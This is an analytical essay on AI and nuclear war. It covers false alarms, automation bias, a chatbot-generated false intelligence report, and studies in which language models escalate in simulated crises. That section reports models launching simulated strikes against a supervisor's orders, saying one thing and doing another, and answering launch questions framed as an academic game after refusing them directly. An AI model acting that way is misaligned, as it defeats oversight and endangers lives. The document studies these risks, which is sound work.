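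The scenario also removes what may be the hardest part of making such a threat, because participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to guess. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, that leaders dislike giving up control, that no state would share the source code and that bluffing would be tempting. They reply that a target only needs to see a reasonable chance that the system exists. That may be true, but the experiments didn't vary how sure participants could be. MPs answering a questionnaire also don't have to consult allies or respond to an Estonian government asking for help.

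Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and say that states should not adopt these systems. A rough calculation supports their advice. Suppose that under a human-controlled threat, there is a 50 per cent chance that NATO crosses the line and a 10 per cent chance that the leader then carries out the threat. The chance of nuclear use is 5 per cent. If automation lowers the chance of crossing by nine points, to 41 per cent, but makes the launch certain, the chance of nuclear use rises to 41 per cent. The numbers are invented apart from the nine points, but the leader would be accepting a far greater danger for a fairly small gain in bargaining power.

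They advise NATO countries to rehearse responses to an automated threat, and nuclear-armed states to strengthen their second-strike forces. Stronger second-strike forces would also reduce the fear of decapitation that makes automation attractive. They also favour a binding agreement against automated nuclear launch, though they admit that checking compliance might be impossible.

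## False alarms and whether people catch the machine's errors

States that reject automatic launch leave the decision to people, but those people still learn of an attack from machines. If they can't tell when the machine is wrong, they add little protection against a war started by mistake. A Soviet officer noticed such an error in 1983, but American missile crews failed to in 2003.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

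Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow whose computers searched satellite data for American missile launches. Ground radars would pick up an incoming missile only later in its flight. The satellite system was meant to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide whether to react (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*).

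The computer reported one launch and then four more. Petrov later told the BBC that a siren howled and he stared for a few seconds at a red screen with the word "launch" on it (quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77*, 2017). Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, which made an American attack seem more plausible than usual. Petrov's orders, according to RFE/RL, were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he judged it to be a false alarm.

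Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radar could not have detected real missiles in the first minutes, so Petrov initially had to rely mostly on his expectations about American strategy and his distrust of the satellites. Either could have misled him. A small strike on Soviet command posts might also have looked like five missiles, and if the same fault had produced 200 false launches, his main argument, that a real attack would be large, would have led him to believe them.

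Popular accounts often exaggerate what Petrov's report could have set off. The website bad.technology's *The Petrov Incident* correctly explains that the satellites mistook sunlight for missiles, but it also claims that relaying the alert would have triggered immediate retaliation under Soviet doctrine. Petrov had no power to launch anything. Perimeter went on duty only in 1985, and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, not launches. If Petrov had confirmed the warning, it would have gone to his superiors and then to leaders who feared a first strike and had only minutes to decide. They might have ordered a launch, or they might have noticed that the radars still showed nothing. Petrov spared them that decision, which mattered a great deal, but other people could still have stopped the false alarm from leading to nuclear war.

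### How much one alarm should count

Petrov's doubts make sense statistically, because nuclear attacks are much rarer than faults. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one, or about once every three years. Over 100 million days, the sensor would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 990 in roughly 101,000, or about 1 per cent.

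A second sensor of the same quality changes this a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both sensors would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but both would give a false alarm on only about 100 days. When both give an alarm, the chance of attack is therefore 91 per cent. If the second sensor detects nothing after it has had time to detect an attack, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Petrov was in roughly this position once the radars had had time to detect missiles and had detected none.

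The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If the chance on a given day rises to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, a single alarm means about a 50 per cent chance of attack. Nobody can measure that starting chance, so leaders have to guess it. Frightened leaders will guess high, so the same alarm will make an attack seem more likely to them.

Now suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both sensors. A faulty update could make it see missiles in both sets of data. It might also learn to treat faint radar echoes as missiles whenever the satellite has already raised an alarm, so that the second reading partly repeats the first. Each sensor would still have the same false alarm rate, but some of the false alarms would now occur together:

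| Share of each sensor's false alarms caused by a common fault | Days with two false alarms, out of 100 million | Chance that two alarms mean an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | about 1,100 | 47% |
| 10% | about 10,100 | 9% |
| 50% | about 50,000 | 2% |
| All | about 100,000 | 1% |

If even one false alarm in a hundred comes from a fault that both sensors share, the odds that two alarms mean a real attack drop to about even. An officer who believes the sensors are independent would still be about 91 per cent sure of an attack, because the alarms look the same whatever caused them. Testing each sensor separately wouldn't reveal the problem. The American practice of confirming a launch with both infrared satellites and radar therefore gives much less protection if the same software interprets both.

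### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. They sent the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

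The computer classified the target and the crew launched the missile, so a human was in the loop. But the crew had almost no way to check the computer's classification. The computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq might have, and the Tornado fit those criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the pilot or navigator. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

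Training made things worse by teaching Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The British inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In early April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts. Patriots launched against 11 targets in the war, according to Breaking Defense, and two of those were allied aircraft, which matches the 18 per cent of engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called "unacceptable". Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that coalition forces had quickly won control of the air, so the threats for which the army had automated the system were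 no longer there. As in the nuclear example, the rarer real threats are, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

John Hawley, an army psychologist, concluded from 35 years of work on Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, asked for more operator involvement and control, SpaceNews reported. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training and followed its rules. US Central Command found that it had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody was clearly to blame, although a person had approved the attack. White's widow later sued Raytheon, which made the missile, according to the AI Incident Database.

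The differences between Petrov's situation and the Patriot crew's matter more than whether he was wiser. Petrov had several minutes, a second kind of sensor to consult and an existing distrust of the first. He also wasn't facing an attack within the next 60 seconds. The crew thought they might die if they waited. A leader whose missiles sit in vulnerable silos is closer to the crew's position, since waiting for better evidence could mean losing the weapons. This is another reason launch on warning is dangerous even when a human makes the decision.

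The problem persists with newer equipment. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely.

### A chatbot's report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) summarises their sources' accounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

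An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write this up as a formal intelligence report, which went out to others in the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

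CNN relied on four unnamed people, the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions, and CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, people caught the error, but very late. The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer in a chat window knows to be careful, but the same claim formatted as an intelligence report looks as if an analyst has checked it. Everyone further along the chain could then act sensibly and still pass on the mistake.

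The officials also had time to check the original intelligence, because a cargo ship moves slowly. A report that a mobile launcher is preparing to fire might leave only minutes for the same check.

### Experiments on automation bias

Incidents like these don't show how often people catch errors, because errors caught early rarely make the news. Experiments can measure this more directly. People with automation bias may act on a system's wrong advice, or fail to act because it gave no alert. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, whose experiment is described below, give the example of the American warship *Vincennes* in 1988. They say the ship's combat system correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output and shot the plane down.

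*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used an aircraft's visible features to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they faced ten scenarios in which the features were partly or fully hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most scenarios, an AI or a human analyst gave advice after the first answer, and participants could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested.

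People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Their estimated probability of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants also switched more in the harder rounds, and less if they had done well during practice. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the pattern across backgrounds to beginners' overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI before they understand its limits. But these figures count every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the AI and only indirectly how often it misled them.

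The follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), is more useful here because it tested future officers and separated good AI advice from bad. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and civilians in 9.0 per cent. From their model, the researchers estimate that cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following the AI when it was wrong, and civilians about 18 per cent.

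So the cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. Their training may be the reason, but the study can't establish that, because the groups differed in other ways. The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and most lived outside the United States. Their practice scores were also much lower, at 52 per cent correct against the cadets' 77 per cent. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. However, the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

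Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, but this figure probably overstates distrust of AI. The 516 cadet cases are close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice. They therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping that answer isn't algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust.

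Less reassuringly, cadets switched more often when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was labelled as still being tested (4.6 per cent). The label didn't make the advice in the experiment any more accurate, although it is reasonable to trust a well-tested system more. The Patriot crews had also learned to trust their system, and a nuclear warning system would come with assurances of extensive testing.

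Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation bias errors with aids that are consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. An early-warning officer may see correct output for years before the first serious false alarm, and so be poorly prepared to doubt it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interface design can also contribute to automation bias, even among highly trained users such as pilots.

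Evidence from simulated nuclear crises is thinner. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) describes a workshop at which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through such a crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. They then discussed how group dynamics, ambiguity and machine-generated outputs had affected their judgment. Such discussions can suggest what to study, but they can't show how often AI misleads people. The cadets judged pictures of aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and the experiment couldn't test whether they would notice an attack the AI had missed.

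### Accurate information and bad decisions

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue that leaders can misuse correct information even if officers catch every error. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 2026, they write that AI could contribute to nuclear war without launching or recommending anything, by amplifying known weaknesses in human judgment. One is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. Another is the tendency to focus on an immediate goal, such as saving troops, and neglect larger but more distant consequences.

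Nearly 3,000 American adults took a survey about an imaginary, winnable ground war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the war, compared with 27.6 per cent when it would kill 2 million. Participants then saw both strikes side by side, and support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

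This second result matters more for decision-support tools. Nobody gave the participants false information, yet the list of options changed how many of them chose a nuclear attack. A program that ranks options for a president could have the same effect without making any factual errors. But the survey involved no AI, and its participants were members of the public with no advisers and no responsibility for the outcome. The claim that AI would make these weaknesses worse is therefore a reasonable inference from the survey, not a finding. McDermott (2026) gives it some support, noting that models built from human input often magnify human biases.

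Slovic and Lin also imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official interprets this as possible preparation for an attack. A state that fears a counterforce strike would also move its launchers to protect them. Better detection would reveal the movement sooner but not the intention behind it. In his conference slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks what "in the loop" would mean if AI-driven screens were a president's only source of information. The president would still make the decision, but could not easily know what the screens had left out.

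The best reply is that AI could also reduce the time pressure that makes these weaknesses so dangerous. If software can process warning data in seconds, leaders have more time to think, consult and wait for a second sensor. An extra minute would probably have saved the Tornado. The software might also make fewer mistakes. In the earlier example, cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of ten would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. Most alarms would still be false, but there would be far fewer of them.

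Armed forces don't always use the time they save to think, though. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US military reportedly used its Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to give commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. An American corps had earlier used the system to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with only 20, which leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

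Nuclear decisions may be different, since leaders have strong reasons to want more time before starting a nuclear war. A government that already relies on launch on warning could benefit from a few extra minutes, but only if it gave officers another source to check and let them report doubts without treating the delay as a failure of duty. Extra time would not prevent psychic numbing, because the people in the survey showed it without the time pressure of incoming missiles.

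## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders in a crisis usually choose from options that advisers have prepared. In the survey about a war with Iran, adding a second option changed how many people preferred a nuclear strike. Advisers may get some of their options from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from vast amounts of text. Researchers have therefore had these models lead or advise imaginary countries in nuclear crises to see what they choose.

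### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models led eight nations through a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, according to a later study, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Some simulations began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and a separate model then described those consequences. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear launches were rare, but the models sometimes justified their actions by the need to deter an opponent or the advantage of striking first.

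Unlike most such studies, a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues had a human comparison group. National security experts and language models played through the same crisis between the United States and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models use nuclear weapons more readily than people do.

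The problem persisted in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues. Better reasoning did not make them safer, and models launched simulated nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes the most detailed experiment. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. The two countries resembled the Cold War superpowers, one with more and better nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army. No human group played for comparison.

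Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They had 30 options:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender
- a return to pre-crisis positions
- eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps
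- ten nuclear steps, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the capital and population centres

At least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, and the level of threatening the other's cities in 16. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum.

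The 95 per cent figure may overstate nuclear use. Payne ranked the options and counted everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher-ranked options are threats against cities. A model that went straight from conventional war to such a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The figure is also easy to confuse with the 95 per cent in the title of the university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), which is the share of games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons.

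A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the accident rule. The rule gave each nuclear step a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme, and it took effect in 18 of the 21 games. Payne chose that rate, so the two accidental wars are weak evidence of how likely such a war is. The models' handling of accidents is more informative. The program notified a model when its own action had escalated by accident, but no model explained this to its opponent, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate.

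### First strikes and deadlines

None of the 30 options was a disarming strike on the opponent's nuclear forces. The closest option was a nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland. The game's rules also made disarming the other side almost impossible, because even an all-out exchange destroyed only about 18 per cent of nuclear forces per turn, before an adjustment for relative strength. The tournament therefore can't show whether the models would choose a disarming strike that might work.

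Payne's simulation shows how the models reasoned about striking first. In one scenario, Payne told each model that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Playing against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn. It wrote that "the window for preemptive action is closing", and interpreted three turns of nuclear warnings as cover for GPT-5.2's final preparations.

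In the same scenario, playing against Gemini, Claude wrote that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". It first returned its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and on the fourth turn it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike. It later escalated gradually and won. Two models thus drew opposite conclusions from the same warning, but each example comes from a single game.

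The effect of deadlines is better supported. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and rarely reached the level of nuclear use. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. In one game, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything, and GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote that nuclear use was "extremely dangerous" but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it won with a tactical nuclear strike.

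The games with deadlines also had more frightening stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the stories from that of the deadlines. But he reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even when told that survival required striking first, which suggests that the deadline mattered. This is worrying for a state with a launch-on-warning posture, because an incoming missile sets this kind of deadline.

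The models also considered credibility, but this rarely calmed a crisis. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it usually did more than it had announced. GPT-5.2's long restraint led opponents to expect more restraint, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. When Claude played itself, each side believed the other's threats, yet they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. Of the 285 explicit conditional threats in the tournament, only 27 per cent were followed by the opponent de-escalating.

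### Why no model gave ground

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most accommodating option they chose, a return to pre-crisis positions, made up about 7 per cent of all choices. Payne suggests that training may make models better at escalating than at giving in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the scoring discouraged concessions, so a human player who understood the rules might not have conceded either. Each turn, the side with the higher-ranked action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory and got nothing in return. The rules gave no points for negotiating a settlement or for saving lives by giving up a province. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the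 same turn, so a model that launched alone could still win.

### Later experiments

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected to find similar escalation but at first did not. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes their simulation of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in which AI players were free to choose their own aims and moves. The players held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the analysts gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided both. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. The analysts ran each version only a few times.

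Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested a situation in which the opponent cannot retaliate, as would be true after a perfect disarming strike. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. They chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch that guaranteed victory. The models were told that their leaders expected to win, and the prompt didn't mention civilians.

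In one version, where the country was so far ahead that it would win anyway, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in all 30 English runs. Gemini 3 Flash launched in 79 per cent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. With the same prompt in Japanese, Sonnet never launched. When Touchent changed the English prompt to tell Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English, its launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent.

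Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. Half the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The rate for nuclear threats ranged from 8 to 22 per cent across models.

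| Study | Models | Size | Options | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | Eight nations, 14 simulated days | 27 | Rare |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | 30 | 95% of games, by a broad count |
| League and Dawson | Not named | Three versions, a few runs each | Any move | Only when one side had orders to prevail |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs per model, scenario and language | 11 | 0–100% of runs, depending on the model and prompt |
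| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | 5 (escalation) | Under 2% of escalation answers |

None of these five studies compared the models with people on the same task.

The gap between 95 per cent and 2 per cent arises partly because each game contains many decisions. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns and involved some 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. Before the final turns, only 28 of the roughly 620 decisions in the tournament reached Payne's threshold for nuclear use, which is under 5 per cent. The number of decisions doesn't explain the whole gap, because the final turns included some of the most extreme choices and real opponents react to each other. But a model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike can still recommend one at some point in a long crisis.

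Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice was unstable. They asked every question five times, and in escalation scenarios all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

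An informal test with newer models suggests that the opponent's identity can matter just as much. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, told models that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their side and that destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern. The scenario doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it is closer to a counterforce decision than the other tests are.

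### Whether the model or the game causes escalation

A model's choices in a crisis simulation may come from its training or from how researchers set up the game. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that they come from the training texts. Classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in the texts that models learn from.

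League and Dawson suspect that the design of the game, especially the instruction to win, explains Payne's results. They admit that they can't tell whether their own results differed because they left out the goals or because they let players make any move. In the last version of their game, nuclear use followed an instruction to Red, which suggests that the goal was responsible. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying the goals and the menu of moves separately. This would cost little and would probably settle much of the dispute.

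Both explanations are probably partly right. Touchent gave nine models the same game and got launch rates from 0 to 100 per cent, so the choice of model clearly matters. Similar training texts can't easily explain that range. Much of it may come from later training, in which developers reward some answers over others. But the same model can behave very differently when the setting changes, as GPT-5.2 did under a deadline. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute between allies over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion.

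Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting had primed the models. He replies that some historical background is useful, that each model played both countries and kept its own style, and that the three models behaved differently from one another under the same briefing. This is a good answer to the claim that the setting dictated each move, but the briefing could still have made all three models more aggressive without removing the differences between them.

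### From simulated crises to real advice

These experiments are most useful for testing a model before anyone relies on its advice. They can reveal that a deadline, a country's name or one sentence in the prompt changes a recommendation. A staff officer who asks only once wouldn't notice this. Touchent also found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but answered it as part of an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't recommend a strike.

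The experiments can't predict how a system in military use would behave. Such a system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say that each system needs separate testing. Payne also expected newer versions to replace the models he tested within a short time, and he wants to repeat the tournament to see which patterns persist.

The games also don't show what leaders would do with a model's advice. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. Payne partly agrees. He told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he expects AI to be used in combat decisions soon, at lower levels of escalation.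 One such decision could be whether to launch a conventional strike on a launcher that might carry a nuclear missile.

The lack of real stakes is a harder problem. Payne suggests that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which the models may lack. But human players in a war game don't face real destruction either, and League and Dawson note that such games also push people towards action. Without results from people playing Payne's game under the same rules, it isn't clear how much of the escalation is peculiar to machines.

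Armed forces may also want AI to play the enemy in exercises. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game about the Arctic that tested whether experts would find an AI-run Russia realistic. An opponent that experts find realistic may still not act as Russia would. In *Position* (2026), Matlin argues that war games run with language models should not inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. One concern is that the same kind of model may both choose the moves and decide their results, so its errors become facts within the game.

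The most important missing experiment would measure how a model's advice changes human decisions. Researchers could give some officers a model's recommendations during a simulated crisis, give others none, and compare what they decide. Some officers would probably accept bad advice too easily, as some of the West Point cadets did, while others might become more cautious after reading a confidently argued case for a nuclear strike.

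## What nuclear-armed states have promised and how they voted at the UN

Governments have responded to fears about AI and nuclear war mainly by promising that people will stay in control. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made or endorsed such a promise. The promises differ in how much of the process they reserve for people. Nearly all cover only a state's own nuclear weapons, not the conventional weapons it might fire at another state's nuclear forces.

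### The wording of each promise

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements. Several come from papers that governments submitted to review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom as nuclear-weapon states. The Blueprint for Action is the outcome document of a 2024 summit in South Korea on the responsible military use of AI.

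| Date | State | Key words | What people should control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | The weapons, at all times |
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Warning, advice, the decision, the order and the launch |
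| 2024 | Blueprint for Action, endorsed by the same three states and Pakistan | The August 2022 formula, with the words "especially crucial" | The same |
| November 2024 | United States and China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| After December 2024 | Pakistan | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons it doesn't specify |
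| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps not only about use |
| May 2026 | United States | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning, advice, the decision, the order and the launch |
| 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general |
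| 2026 | France | A reference to the August 2022 formula | The same as in 2022 |

Some of these statements specify who should be in control. Britain promises political control, the United States refers to the president's decisions, and Russia mentions strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. China and India mention only humans, a term that would also include a duty officer.

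In its statement, Pakistan notes that some states have committed themselves to meaningful human control, supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but doesn't quite promise such control over its own weapons. Its endorsement of the Blueprint is the firmer commitment.

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, made his country's promise at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. India will probably find it easy to keep for now. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two analysts at the Indian think tank ORF, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because politicians control the weapons closely and Indian military AI is at an early stage. But the paper also recommends that India upgrade its command systems and warns it against rigid doctrine.

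### What "informing and executing" adds to "the decision to use"

Suppose software combines satellite and radar data, reports an attack, and ranks three possible responses. A president picks the top-ranked one, and the software sends the order to missiles that launch without any action by their crews. This arrangement would satisfy the statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024, because a person made the decision.

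In the stricter August 2022 wording, the three governments promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing" and "executing" a decision. Informing a decision includes detecting the attack and preparing the options, and executing it includes sending the order and launching the missiles. The broader wording matters because the false alarms and biased menus of options in the earlier cases all arose before anyone made a decision.

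The formula still lets governments decide for themselves which actions are critical, and they haven't defined "involvement". An officer who reads a warning on a screen and forwards it is involved, even if they haven't checked that it's accurate. The Arms Control Association notes that states haven't agreed on any definitions or limits for the use of AI tools in nuclear operations.

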